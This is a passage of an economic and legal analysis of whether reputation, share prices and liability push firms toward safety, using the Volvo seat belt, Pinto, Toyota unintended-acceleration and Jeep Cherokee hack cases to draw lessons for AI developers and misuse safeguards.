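Firms might also invest in safety because it wins customers. In 1956 Ford promoted safety under the name Lifeguard and offered seat belts for an extra $9. Robert McNamara, then a Ford executive, championed the campaign, but it gave Ford no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Three years later Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard and let its competitors use the design. Volvo became one of the most recognised car brands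 in the world. Arbel (2026) tells both stories in *Catalytic Regulation* and argues that American AI needs a Volvo moment.

Arbel's explanation is that Volvo saw what its rivals had missed, that buyers cared about safety and reliability as well as horsepower. The two cases also differ in other ways. Ford sold belts as an optional extra, so each buyer had to decide whether to spend $9 on them, while every Volvo had one. Ford was also competing with Chevrolet for the whole mass market, whereas a midsize Swedish company could do well by selling to the minority who cared most about safety. Since Volvo gave the design away, whatever it gained must have come from its reputation and not from having a feature that others lacked. This is not firm evidence, because it compares only two companies, Volvo's success had other causes, and we remember Volvo partly because it succeeded.

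The more important difference for misuse is that a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, so Volvo could sell its belt to the people it would save. An AI developer cannot do that with a filter that mainly protects strangers. The closest AI equivalent of the seat belt is protection against prompt injection, which a business would want in order to protect itself. Arbel seems to concede this by proposing, among other things, tax credits for buyers of AI systems certified for qualities that markets do not fully price in, including safeguards against autonomous misuse.

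The history of seat belts also shows that a good example can spread slowly. Federal law required belts in new American cars nine years after Volvo made them standard in its own, and three-point belts took decades to become universal.

### Whether the penalty is large enough

A fall in share price penalizes a firm, but whether the penalty changes what the firm spends on prevention depends on how likely it is and how much the firm saves by taking the risk. Bromiley and Marcus estimated these savings and the legal costs for a car like the Pinto, in 1981 dollars. Fixing the fuel tank would have cost $11 to $23 a car. By leaving it unfixed on 1.5 million cars and launching early, a manufacturer would have gained $28.9 million to $54.6 million. Legal claims would have cost it $23.6 million to $33.6 million. Without a recall, the manufacturer would still have gained $5.3 million to $21 million,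 so lawsuits alone would not have deterred it.

A 0.64% fall in Ford's stock market value of $4.2 billion is a loss of about $27 million. With that loss added, the dangerous car loses money on average only if the chance of a recall is above 20% on the low estimate of the gain, or 79% on the high one. Between 1981 and 1987, only seven of NHTSA's 29 recall requests led to a recall, and many defects never prompted a request.

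Managers must also notice the penalty for it to influence them. The share price rose in about 40% of the recalls. A Ford financial officer concluded that the market was an unreliable guide because the company's shares had fallen on the day a court acquitted it in a Pinto case and risen after it announced a quarterly loss.

Reputation gives very large firms a stronger incentive to adopt safeguards. The monitoring system in the earlier example paid for itself if damages and reputational loss together came to $6 billion per attack. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At that valuation, a fall of less than 0.5% would cost it $6 billion. A fall of 0.89%, the average for cyber incidents, would cost it about $11 billion, enough to justify the safeguard if the public always traced the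 attack to the model. If they traced only half of such attacks, the expected loss would be $5.6 billion, just short of enough. A developer worth $10 billion would lose $89 million, which is far too little. This calculation applies a percentage from incidents that mostly hurt a firm's own customers to harm done to strangers. It also assumes that giant firms lose the same share of their value as ordinary ones, though Song and colleagues' results suggest that they lose less.

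Firms seem to learn from recalls. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert) followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. This is more encouraging for defects, which a carmaker can fix before many more people are hurt, than for an attack that does billions of dollars of damage the first time.

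For most of their history, leading AI developers had no share price to study. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed only in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. OpenAI has put off its listing until the first half of 2027. Investors price a private company only when it raises money, often months apart, so nobody can isolate the effect of one incident. Google and Meta have been public for years, but most of their value comes from advertising, so even a misuse scandal big enough to worry an AI developer could move their share prices too little to distinguish from ordinary daily changes.

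## Toyota and unintended acceleration

Share prices are little help in understanding how managers decide whether to fix a danger or hide it. Toyota's handling of unintended acceleration, in which a car speeds up or keeps going against the driver's wishes, is better evidence because prosecutors had the company's internal documents. They wrote their account, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, to support a fraud charge, so it is not a balanced history, but in 2014 Toyota admitted that it was accurate and promised never to contradict it.

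Toyota had to deal with two separate faults. A loose or ill-fitting rubber floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, often at full throttle. In some cars, a plastic part inside the pedal could make it stick partway down, which engineers called "sticky pedal."

### From the floor mats to the cancelled repair

In 2007, after a series of complaints, NHTSA opened an investigation into Toyota's Lexus ES350 saloon. Toyota denied that any vehicle needed a recall. Meanwhile, its engineers were finding that several models, including most of those NHTSA was concerned about, had design features that made it easier for a floor mat to trap the pedal, such as too little room between the pressed pedal and the floor, but Toyota did not share these findings with NHTSA. That September it negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats and no vehicles. Toyota celebrated the outcome in an internal e-mail, because a recall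 of the pedals would have meant "upwards of $100 million + in unnecessary costs".

Shortly afterwards, Toyota's engineers adopted a guideline that required at least 10 millimetres between the pressed pedal and the floor. But Toyota applied it only when it fully redesigned a model, about once every three to five years, so it kept building cars that did not meet the guideline.

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES350 crashed near San Diego, killing the driver, an off-duty highway patrol officer, and three passengers. A dealer had put in a mat meant for a larger Lexus, and the mat held the accelerator down. Someone in the car called the emergency services as it passed 100 miles per hour. The car had no brake override, a feature that closes the throttle when the driver brakes firmly.

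Newspapers accused Toyota of hiding defects. On 25 September NHTSA asked Toyota to recall eight models and said it would open an investigation if the company refused. Toyota agreed three days later.

By then Toyota also knew about sticky pedal. European customers had reported it in 2008, and in spring 2009 Toyota told its supplier to use a different plastic in new European pedals and to prepare the same change for the United States. Around the day of the San Diego crash, staff in California reported a case in Arizona as "critical". On 9 September an American employee circulated a list of 39 warranty claims that might have the same cause. On 17 September Toyota reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car, and on 5 October it ordered the first American design change, an urgent one that required the supplier to scrap its old stock.

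On 21 October Toyota cancelled the change. Managers told staff to warn the factories by word of mouth and to put nothing in writing. The supplier received no written notice either. Toyota admitted that it did this to prevent NHTSA from learning about sticky pedal. The factories kept fitting the faulty pedals to new cars.

Toyota also held back improvements unrelated to sticky pedal. The Corolla, one of its best-selling cars in America, was not among the eight recalled models, although its pedal touched the floor when pressed and an engineer had ranked it among the three worst for trapping the pedal. On 26 November, the day after Toyota announced its remedy for the eight, the group in Japan that decided on recalls told engineers not to improve other models for the North American market unless they were already being fully redesigned. Its stated reason was that authorities and consumers would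 think "we have admitted having defective vehicles".

In December Toyota reissued the pedal change but classed it as minor, which let factories use up the old pedals and made the change harder for NHTSA to notice. It also forbade a bulletin telling dealers how to repair sticky pedals. Toyota would have had to disclose that bulletin to NHTSA. Meanwhile, it assured customers on its American website that it had addressed the "root cause" of the problem.

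Toyota told NHTSA about the design changes on 16 January 2010, while a news outlet was preparing a feature on an Avalon in New Jersey whose pedal had apparently stuck three times. Five days later it recalled every American car with the suspect pedals. The same day NHTSA raised new complaints about floor mats, and Toyota immediately added the Corolla and two other models to the mat recall. It then told the public and Congress that it had first learned of sticky pedals in the United States in October 2009 and had fixed them within 90 days. According to an internal report, one employee who read the original European complaints said, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told."

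In March 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion, then the largest penalty of its kind for a carmaker, on top of more than $66 million in civil penalties from NHTSA. Prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud but agreed to drop the charge after three years if it kept to the terms. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Toyota Gets Prosecution Deferred, No Corporate Crime Plea, No Individuals Charges* reports that Toyota did not have to plead guilty and that no individuals were charged. The $1.2 billion was about 0.65% of the $184 billion that Toyota's car business took in during the financial year of the concealment.

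### What NASA tested

Neither fault involved software. But with the 2002 Camry, Toyota had begun replacing the mechanical link between the pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's power, with sensors, a motor and a computer. Many people suspected that this system could open the throttle by itself, and in 2010 NHTSA asked NASA engineers to find out.

The team used automated tools to search more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry for logic that could open the throttle. They also tested six cars that NHTSA had bought from owners who had complained, exposing them to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used for certification. The interference sometimes slowed or stalled an engine but never sped one up. They also studied complaints. NHTSA received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration about all makes from 2000 to 2010, of which 3,054 concerned Toyota's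 vehicles. Reports did not rise across Toyota's models when electronic throttles arrived, but they rose when the subject was in the news.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle without leaving a fault code. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, with the right resistances and timing. The team found one pedal in which a tin whisker, a hair-like growth of metal, had created the first fault, but found no car with both faults and no sign of the pattern in warranty records. The other was a software failure in the main processor that the monitoring system would miss, but the team found nothing in the code that would cause one.

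NASA's investigation concluded that the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings that drivers described, but added that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur". *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) quotes Ray LaHood, the Transportation Secretary, as announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". LaHood treated the failure to find an electronic cause as proof that none existed.

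NHTSA also had evidence for its view from its 2010 inspections of cars involved in alleged incidents. Some had event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed and pedal data around a crash. The recorders indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator and had braked only in the last second or so, or not at all. Most complaints involved cars that had been stationary or moving slowly, and NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) attributes these mainly to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. Pedal error explains many complaints, but it doesn't show what happened in any particular crash without a recorder.

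### The Bookout trial

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car would not stop. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks of 150 and 25 feet before the car hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Neither the mat recall nor the pedal recall covered the car, so the plaintiffs blamed the software. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

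Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, examined Toyota's code for about 18 months in a guarded room. The slides for his testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, set out a theory in several steps.

The engine computer runs 24 programs, or tasks, at once. One, which the court called Task X, reads the accelerator pedal and recalculates the throttle opening every 8 milliseconds. The operating system tracks which tasks are running with one bit for each, so if a software bug or an electrical disturbance changes Task X's bit, the task stops. The throttle can then stay at its last setting whatever the driver does with the accelerator. The main processor's five fail-safes are all part of Task X, so they stop too. A separate chip checks for a mismatch, but only when the driver presses or releases the brake. If the driver is already braking when the task stops, the check may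 not act until the driver releases the brake completely. When Barr's side deliberately stopped the task in a moving car, the throttle stayed open for 30 seconds and the car passed 90 miles per hour.

Barr also found that NASA had worked from wrong information. NASA believed that the 2005 Camry's memory had hardware to detect and correct such errors, but it did not. Toyota had told NASA that one critical area of memory was at most 41% full, but Barr calculated 94%, which left far less room before it overflowed and corrupted adjacent data. Neither NASA nor Toyota had seen the code for the separate chip, which Toyota bought from a supplier.

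Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the plaintiffs' other software expert, argued that Toyota's design and testing could not have made the system safe. Both pedal signals passed through the same part of the same chip, so a single fault there could corrupt both. He also calculated that if a chip suffers one random fault every 100,000 hours and 2% of those are dangerous, there are 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. A year's production of about 430,000 Camrys, each driven for an hour a day, runs for 157 million hours a year and would have about 31 dangerous faults. Many would do nothing noticeable, and the fail-safes would catch others. He estimated that Toyota's testing, including driving and tests of separate software modules, came to perhaps one or two hours per car produced, too little to find failures this rare.

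In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's estate. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed punitive damages. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set them, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of both Toyota and NHTSA. Toyota had won earlier trials over unintended acceleration, including one in Los Angeles two weeks before, but Koopman describes Bookout as the only case about the throttle software to have reached trial. The consultancy later counted more than 250 injury and death cases that Toyota went on to settle (*NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*).

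### Did the software cause the crash?

Barr could not identify the specific bug with certainty, and he testified only that the failure of Task X was more likely than not the cause. Critics of the verdict accept that the code may have been poor but doubt that it could have caused this crash. Their argument depends on where the driver's foot was when the task stopped:

- If her foot was on the accelerator, the throttle would stick open. But as soon as she pressed the brake, the separate chip would notice the mismatch and close the throttle about a fifth of a second later.
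- If her foot was on the brake, she must already have taken it off the accelerator. Task X runs every 8 milliseconds, so it would have returned the throttle to idle before her foot reached the brake. The throttle would then stick at idle, and the brakes would stop the car.
- If her foot was on neither pedal, the throttle would almost certainly be at idle too.

Bookout said she braked to leave the highway, and the plaintiffs argued that the trouble began on the exit ramp, so the throttle was probably already closed. For Barr's theory to hold, something else must have opened it. He suggested that memory corruption could behave like "ricocheting bullets", both stopping the task and overwriting the throttle setting. This is possible, but he had no evidence that it happened in Bookout's car, and he identified no bug that would do both. If the two errors were independent and each had a one in a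 million chance of occurring on a given trip, the chance of both would be one in a trillion. The chance would be much higher if one error caused the other, but nobody showed how that could happen.

NHTSA raised similar objections in 2015, when it denied a request to investigate Corollas. It pointed out that nobody had reproduced unintended acceleration from this cause in ordinary driving. When Barr's side deliberately stopped Task X, the throttle never opened further by itself and the brakes kept working. This is consistent with the car that passed 90 miles per hour, because its throttle was already open and stayed open. If such failures were common, drivers should also have complained of accelerators that stopped responding and engines that lost power during braking, but NHTSA found no sign of this in complaints or warranty records.

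Barr answered that restarting the car erases the evidence, and that with 24 tasks there are more than 16 million combinations of tasks that could fail, too many to test. In NHTSA's view, this makes his theory impossible to check. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the plaintiffs had hired Barr and NHTSA was defending its earlier conclusion. NHTSA also acknowledged that the Corollas used a different supplier's software. Barr says he tried to contact the agency about his findings but never heard from anyone there.

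The skid marks, which the plaintiffs' lawyer thought decisive, show that Bookout was trying to stop. They do not prove that she was pressing the brake pedal, because the parking brake acts on the rear wheels and could have left the marks. The plaintiffs' experts had a better argument, that the car would have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed, but pressing the accelerator by mistake would also explain the long skid. The evidence gave the jury good reason to find that Toyota had been careless with its software, but much weaker reason to find that the software caused the crash.

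When juries hold firms responsible for sloppy work even though nobody can prove the cause, deterrence is affected in two opposite ways. Firms find it harder to escape liability, which in Shavell's terms raises q. But a firm that may have to pay for crashes it did not cause has less reason to think that careful work will protect it. The lawsuit also revealed facts about the code that NASA's investigation had missed, because a hostile expert had far more time with the code and the court could make Toyota answer questions.

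### Did reputation and liability work?

The case for saying yes is that Toyota paid heavily, recalled the cars and changed how it worked. The larger identifiable costs were:

| Date | Cost | Reason | Time since Toyota cancelled the pedal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2012 | More than $66 million | NHTSA's civil penalties | 6 months to 3 years |
| December 2012 | $1.6 billion | Settlement with owners over economic losses (Toyota denied the claims) | 3 years |
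| October 2013 | $3 million | Bookout verdict | 4 years |
| March 2014 | $1.2 billion | Penalty for misleading consumers | 4 years 5 months |

The total is about $2.87 billion, excluding the punitive damages that Toyota avoided and private settlements of unknown size. Toyota saved $100 million in 2007, so its decision to resist a recall was a bad bet unless the chance of this outcome was below about 3.5%. But this comparison overstates the deterrent, because much of the cost came from the deception in 2009 and 2010, which managers in 2007 had no reason to foresee. They could see a certain saving and a small legal risk. NHTSA's maximum fine for a related series of violations was then under $20 million.

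Publicity and pressure from the regulator moved Toyota to act within days. It agreed to recall the eight models three days after NHTSA threatened an investigation, added three more on the day the agency raised new complaints, and disclosed the sticky pedal problem while a news outlet was preparing its story. The lawsuits and the criminal penalty came too late to affect any of these decisions, though they may have influenced later ones at Toyota and other carmakers.

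The argument against relying on reputation is that Toyota's fear for its brand helped cause the concealment. Toyota admitted that it misled people as part of "efforts to defend its brand image" after the San Diego crash, and its worst conduct came when public attention was highest. The internal e-mail from 2007, by contrast, was about money.

A small change to the earlier model shows how reputation can have this effect. Let p be the probability of harm, d the chance that the public finds out and blames the firm, and L the loss if it does. The firm's expected reputational loss is p·d·L. The firm can reduce this loss by lowering p with a safeguard or d with secrecy, and secrecy is usually cheaper. With p at 1%, d at 50% and L at $2 billion, the expected loss is $10 million, and halving either p or d saves the firm $5 million. A repair can also raise d, as Toyota feared when it refused to improve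 the Corolla. If the repair halves p but raises d to 100%, the expected loss is still $10 million, and the firm has also paid for the repair.

Exposure does make concealment more damaging to a company. Attorney General Eric Holder said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* that a recall may damage a company's reputation but that deceiving customers makes the damage "far more lasting". A company that expects to be caught should therefore be honest, but Toyota's managers evidently did not expect to be. Investigators used legal powers to get the documents that proved them wrong, and reputation alone would not have produced those documents. The managers also had a reason for secrecy besides reputation. They were trying to avoid a larger recall, which the law would have required Toyota to pay for.

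Toyota is one company, and we know its story in detail because it was caught. A carmaker that responds to bad publicity by quietly fixing its cars leaves no fraud case behind, so this case doesn't show how often reputational pressure leads to repairs and how often to concealment. It also involved defects rather than misuse, and the defects mostly endangered Toyota's own customers, the people reputation should protect best. With misuse, part of the blame falls on the criminal, which makes L smaller. But the incentive to hide what the company knows could be much the same, since a developer that finds criminals using its model can report them, strengthen its safeguards or say nothing.

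### What changed afterwards

Toyota's chief legal officer in North America said that the recalls and the investigation had led to fundamental changes in the company, according to Automotive Fleet. Until at least February 2010, a group in Japan decided on recalls of Toyota's American cars. By 2014 Toyota had a chief quality officer and a product safety executive for North America. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), the agreement that deferred the prosecution, also required Toyota to hire an independent monitor for three years. The monitor would check whether Toyota's public statements about safety were accurate, whether accident reports reached the right engineers, and whether its technical reports from the field met legal requirements. The monitor could not review whether Toyota's safety decisions were correct, which remained NHTSA's job.

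Toyota also added a brake override to some recent models through a software update, which Koopman lists with the economic-loss settlement. NASA had said that this feature protects drivers whether the cause is electronic, software or mechanical. In Barr's view, Toyota could have built a similar check into the 2005 Camry's monitoring chip at no extra cost per car, because the chip had spare capacity and already received the necessary signals. This leaves out the cost of writing and testing the software, but that would have been small when spread over hundreds of thousands of cars. The theory predicts that firms will adopt cheap safeguards that protect their own customers, but Toyota did so only after a scandal.

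In 2012, a National Academies panel judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigations into Toyota's electronics, but thought the agency was poorly prepared for similar cases in the future. It advised NHTSA to take a larger part in the industry's work on standards for safe electronics, set up a standing committee of technical advisers, and review whether its defects office had the skills it needed. The panel also wanted event data recorders in all new cars. NHTSA proposed requiring them later that year, but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because almost every new car already had one.

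Congress raised the cap on NHTSA's fines to $35 million in 2012, and to $105 million in 2015 after scandals at other companies, but it did not tell carmakers how to make their software safe. NASA had recommended that NHTSA consider regulation, and pointed to the controls that railways, aviation and medicine already use for systems that lives depend on. Koopman noted that as of September 2014 the United States had no such rule for cars, and carmakers were free to ignore the software guidelines their own industry had published 20 years earlier.

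## The Jeep hack and the first cybersecurity recall

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used their laptops to take over a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter for *Wired* was driving it. They could change its speed and control its brakes. Two days after *Wired* published the story, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, the first recall over a cybersecurity risk. Toyota had recalled its cars after a trapped pedal killed four people. The weakness in the Jeep is not known to have hurt anybody, so this case tests whether a firm will deal with a danger before it does harm.

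The hackers got in through Uconnect, a radio and navigation system that the supplier Harman made for Fiat Chrysler. It accepted commands over the mobile phone network without checking who had sent them, and it was connected to the computers that control the car. With a lot more work, an intruder could use that connection to reach the brakes.

### Eighteen months from test to recall

The best record of what Fiat Chrysler knew is the chronology that its American company, FCA US (2015), sent to NHTSA on the day of the recall. In January 2014 an outside firm tried to break into the system as a test and found the opening. Harman began work on improvements at once, and the main fix went into new 2015 models that July. Owners of cars already on the road didn't get a fix for another year. The company's list of suspect 2013 and 2014 models includes cars built as late as 1 December 2014, nearly eleven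 months after the test.

Fiat Chrysler also heard about the problem from Miller and Valasek. They had worked with the company for nearly nine months before publishing, according to *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team.

On 14 July 2015 a company committee approved a free software update for all affected owners, and letters and e-mails to notify them, but did not call this a recall. The company informed NHTSA the next day and released the update on 16 July. On 21 July *Wired* published its article and NHTSA asked for a formal safety recall. On 23 July the committee decided that the weakness was not a defect under the law, but that the company would conduct a recall anyway out of "an abundance of caution".

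The denial mattered because, by the company's reading, the five working days for reporting a safety defect never began. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reported that Senator Edward Markey asked why the company had taken nine months to order a recall after learning of the gap. The company ordered the recall eighteen months after the test.

In its defence, the company said it had not known until that month exactly how anyone could take control of a car, according to Claims Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Didn’t Notify Regulators About Hack Risk for 18 Months*. This defence has some merit, because the testers had found only the security gap, and Miller and Valasek showed that an attacker could use it to reach the brakes. But the company had thought the gap worth closing on new cars a year earlier.

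### Who moved the company

The update came out five days before the *Wired* article, so the article cannot have caused it. The researchers' plan to present their work probably did. Fiat Chrysler said that it contacted NHTSA after Miller and Valasek told it they would speak in August at Black Hat, a security conference. The company had gone nearly nine months after a private warning without releasing an update for existing owners, then released one within weeks of learning the publication date. It complained that publishing such details could help criminals. That risk is real, and the disclosure study that Anderson and Moore cite found that disclosure led to more attacks as well as faster fixes. In this case, though, the remote route into the cars was closed before the details came out.

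The article's own effect is harder to isolate, because the researchers had already given NHTSA their report on 20 July, a day before the agency asked for a recall. That date comes from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the notice that opened its inquiry into whether the recall worked. The article did alarm owners. The agency's closing summary, reproduced in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, lists 30 reports of suspected hacking, 26 of them after the article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, and NHTSA confirmed none.

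NHTSA turned an optional update into a recall, which brought a legal duty to notify owners, regular public figures on repairs, and an official check on whether the remedy worked. Its legal position was weak, because a court would have wanted proof of substantial numbers of failures, actual or likely, and the only known takeover was the researchers' own. Yet Fiat Chrysler gave way in two days. It was about to accept a $105 million penalty for its handling of other recalls, so it had reason to avoid another dispute with the regulator. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* on two of those recalls records that, in the settlement, the company admitted breaking the law and accepted an independent monitor. A company with a cleaner record might have contested the recall. Because Fiat Chrysler did not, no court had to decide whether a hackable weakness counts as a safety defect.

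In September 2015 NHTSA (2015) used its power to demand Fiat Chrysler's security standards, its reports of break-in tests, and a description of how its cars detected and recorded attacks. Failure to answer could cost the company $7,000 a day up to $17.35 million, a maximum it would take almost seven years to reach. The question about detection was a good one because Fiat Chrysler had stressed that it knew of no real-world hack, which is reassuring only if it would have noticed one. A Senate survey had found that only two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to an attack.

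Sprint, a mobile carrier with no duties under vehicle safety law, provided the fastest protection by blocking the remote route on its own network. It finished a trial in one market on 22 July and covered the whole country the next day, and owners did not have to do anything. The block also protected cars that Fiat Chrysler did not yet know were vulnerable. In a later chronology, FCA US (2015) told NHTSA that it had discovered only on 3 August that some Jeep Renegades had the same weakness.

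The recall notice, as copied in *NHTSA Recall #15V461000*, warned that the block might not have reached every car and did not cover other ways in. But the block removed most of the danger in about two days, and the chronologies do not explain why nobody arranged it in January 2014. Like Sprint, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can close a route to misuse centrally, but it will do so promptly only if somebody decides that the problem is urgent.

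Harman sold similar equipment to other carmakers, so NHTSA opened an investigation on 29 July, according to the notice printed by Autoblog (2015). Harman's chief executive said that no other vehicle had the weakness, and the agency eventually agreed. When it closed the case in January 2016, it had found that Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley cars with Harman radios had safety systems that would stop hackers, Claims Journal (2016) reported. CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio* explains that Audi, for instance, kept its online services on a separate piece of hardware, with a gateway between them and the rest of the car. Some manufacturers had therefore adopted better protection than Fiat Chrysler without any American rule requiring it, although the evidence for this came mostly from the manufacturers and their supplier.

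### How many cars got the update

Updating the cars themselves took much longer than closing the remote route. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners a USB drive with the new software, and they could also download it or go to a dealer. Letters began going out on 25 August 2015. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives these totals:

| Report filed | Vehicles counted as remedied | Share of those recalled | Added since the last report |
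|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% | |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% | 430,427 |
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 75% | 90,801 |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% | 76,226 |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% | 225,123 |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98% | 31,263 |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% | 6,467 |

By mid-2016 the recall was slowing, as one would expect. The keen owners had acted, and each quarter added fewer cars to the total than the one before. Then the total rose by 225,123 in a single quarter, three times the previous quarter's gain.

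The filings define "remedied" vehicles as those "either remedied, inspected without needing remedy, or returned to inventory", so a car that already had the newer software could count even though its owner had done nothing. Fiat Chrysler gave no reason for the jump. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), from July 2016, says the company finished notifying owners in September 2015, but the 2017 version changes that date to June 2017. A new round of letters would explain a late jump, but so would a reclassification of cars that needed no work. I would put more trust in the 80% from July 2016 as a measure of how far the recall had got by ordinary means, and treat the final 99% as an upper bound on the share of owners who installed anything.

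We also do not know how many owners would have installed the update without a recall. Fiat Chrysler had already planned to send letters and offer the software for free. The recall added the mailed drives, the public count and the agency's supervision. These probably made a large difference, but that is unproven.

### Flynn v. FCA

About two weeks after the *Wired* article, Brian Flynn and three other customers sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased one of the affected vehicles. They claimed they had overpaid, because they would have paid less or bought something else if they had known about the weakness. Nobody had hacked their cars, so they had no crash or injury to sue over.

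They needed this theory because of standing, the rule that a US federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff shows a concrete injury. In 2013, the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* that a threatened injury counts only if it is "certainly impending". A possible future attack by an unknown criminal does not qualify. An overpayment seems to avoid this problem because the buyer lost the money at the time of sale.

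The first judge, Michael Reagan, accepted this in 2016. According to the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Declines Connected Vehicle Lawsuit*, whose writers had drafted a brief on the manufacturers' side, he reasoned that the plaintiffs could have standing if they later proved that the recall had left weaknesses in place and that these reduced the value of their cars. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California threw out an almost identical suit against Toyota and other companies. Reagan admitted that the two decisions conflicted but let his case continue, and in July 2018 he certified three classes of owners, in Illinois, Michigan and Missouri. The classes had more than 220,000 members claiming $440 million, or about $2,000 each, according to FCA US's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2018), which asked the Supreme Court to step in. The Court declined in January 2019.

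For a while, the weakness looked expensive. The petition quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer as predicting a "tidal wave" of similar suits. But Judge Reagan retired, and in March 2020 his successor dismissed the case. Yandle (2020), in *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al*, doubted that the system was defective, since the plaintiffs' own expert accepted that "vulnerabilities happen" and only the researchers had ever exploited this one. The plaintiffs had tried to measure their loss by surveying consumers about the features they would pay for, but they had no evidence that the cars' resale value had fallen, and none of them had sold a car at a loss or stopped driving one. In the judge's view, they had received what they bargained for.

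The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in July 2022 on a narrower ground. Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022) explains that plaintiffs must produce evidence of an injury once a defendant disputes standing with facts, and that these plaintiffs had kept relying on allegations. They cited their experts' reports on appeal, but the court held that this came "far too late", according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2022). So the ruling leaves room for a plaintiff who can prove that a security weakness lowered a car's price. The court also credited Fiat Chrysler with having "immediately issued a recall", which is true only when counting from the magazine article and leaving out the previous eighteen months.

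A fall in price would be hard to prove because prices drop only if buyers learn about a weakness and care about it. This is Akerlof's lemons problem again. Customers who do not know about a weakness cannot punish a careless firm, and they cannot prove a loss in court either. When a weakness does become public, the firm can repair it, which undermines any claim that the car is still worth less. Liability therefore matters only if a criminal exploits the weakness first. A manufacturer that has found a weakness has to weigh the certain cost of fixing it against the possibility of a lawsuit, which requires an attack, a victim who can trace it and a court that accepts the proof. Fiat Chrysler moved slowly in 2014, as one would expect from a firm making that calculation.

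Most victims of AI misuse are in a worse position than Flynn, because people who are not customers cannot even claim to have overpaid.

### Should anyone pay for a harm that did not occur?

Manufacturers argue that this gap in liability is right because courts exist to compensate injured people, and nobody was injured here. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers (2018), a trade association that counted Fiat Chrysler among its members, told the Supreme Court that a federal agency had already supervised a free repair and found that it worked, so the lawsuit could only add costs and extract a settlement. Fiat Chrysler argued in its petition that no connected product can be totally secure, so if a weakness alone were an injury, the buyer of any such product could sue whenever a researcher found a flaw. Trade groups also warned that such suits would make companies share less information about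 weaknesses and release patches too early.

The size of the claim supports them. At the $12.5 million per life used in the earlier airliner example, damages of $2,000 a car would match the danger only if hackers could be expected to kill one person for every 6,250 cars, or 224 people across all 1.4 million. Nothing in the record suggests a risk that large, especially after Sprint's block. A firm facing damages like this for every flaw would have good reason to stop hiring people to look for flaws.

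Still, Fiat Chrysler should have paid something for the delay. For eighteen months it left its customers and everyone else on the road exposed to a danger it at least partly knew about, and neither the lawsuit nor the recall penalized it for waiting. Letting victims sue after an attack works for a single crash. It works much less well for an attack on thousands of cars at once, which is the kind that makes people worry about connected cars and could cause more damage than the manufacturer is able to pay for. A modest penalty for late reporting would suit the problem better than $440 million in refunds. It would not require an injured plaintiff, but it would require a regulator willing to treat a security weakness as a defect.

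### GM's quick fix, and the recalls since

In the same month, another hacker found a flaw in the phone app for OnStar, General Motors' connected-car service. GM learned of it on 29 July and had patched its server by the next morning, a spokesman said. By the end of that day it had also found a second route, which let an attacker unlock and start an iPhone owner's car, and fixed the app. There was no recall, lawsuit or order from the regulator.

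GM's quick fix is the best evidence in the episode for relying on reputation. But GM had an easier task than Fiat Chrysler, so its speed doesn't show that it cared more. GM could fix most of the problem on its own server, cheaply and without drivers' help, while Fiat Chrysler's software was in more than a million cars. Sprint's block is a closer comparison, since it also took days once somebody wanted it. GM was also working in the week after the Jeep recall, with the hacker due to present his findings at a conference on 7 August, so it had good reason to fear being next. Its speed fits the theory's prediction that firms adopt cheap safeguards for their own customers without a mandate, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do when the fix is expensive or nobody is watching.

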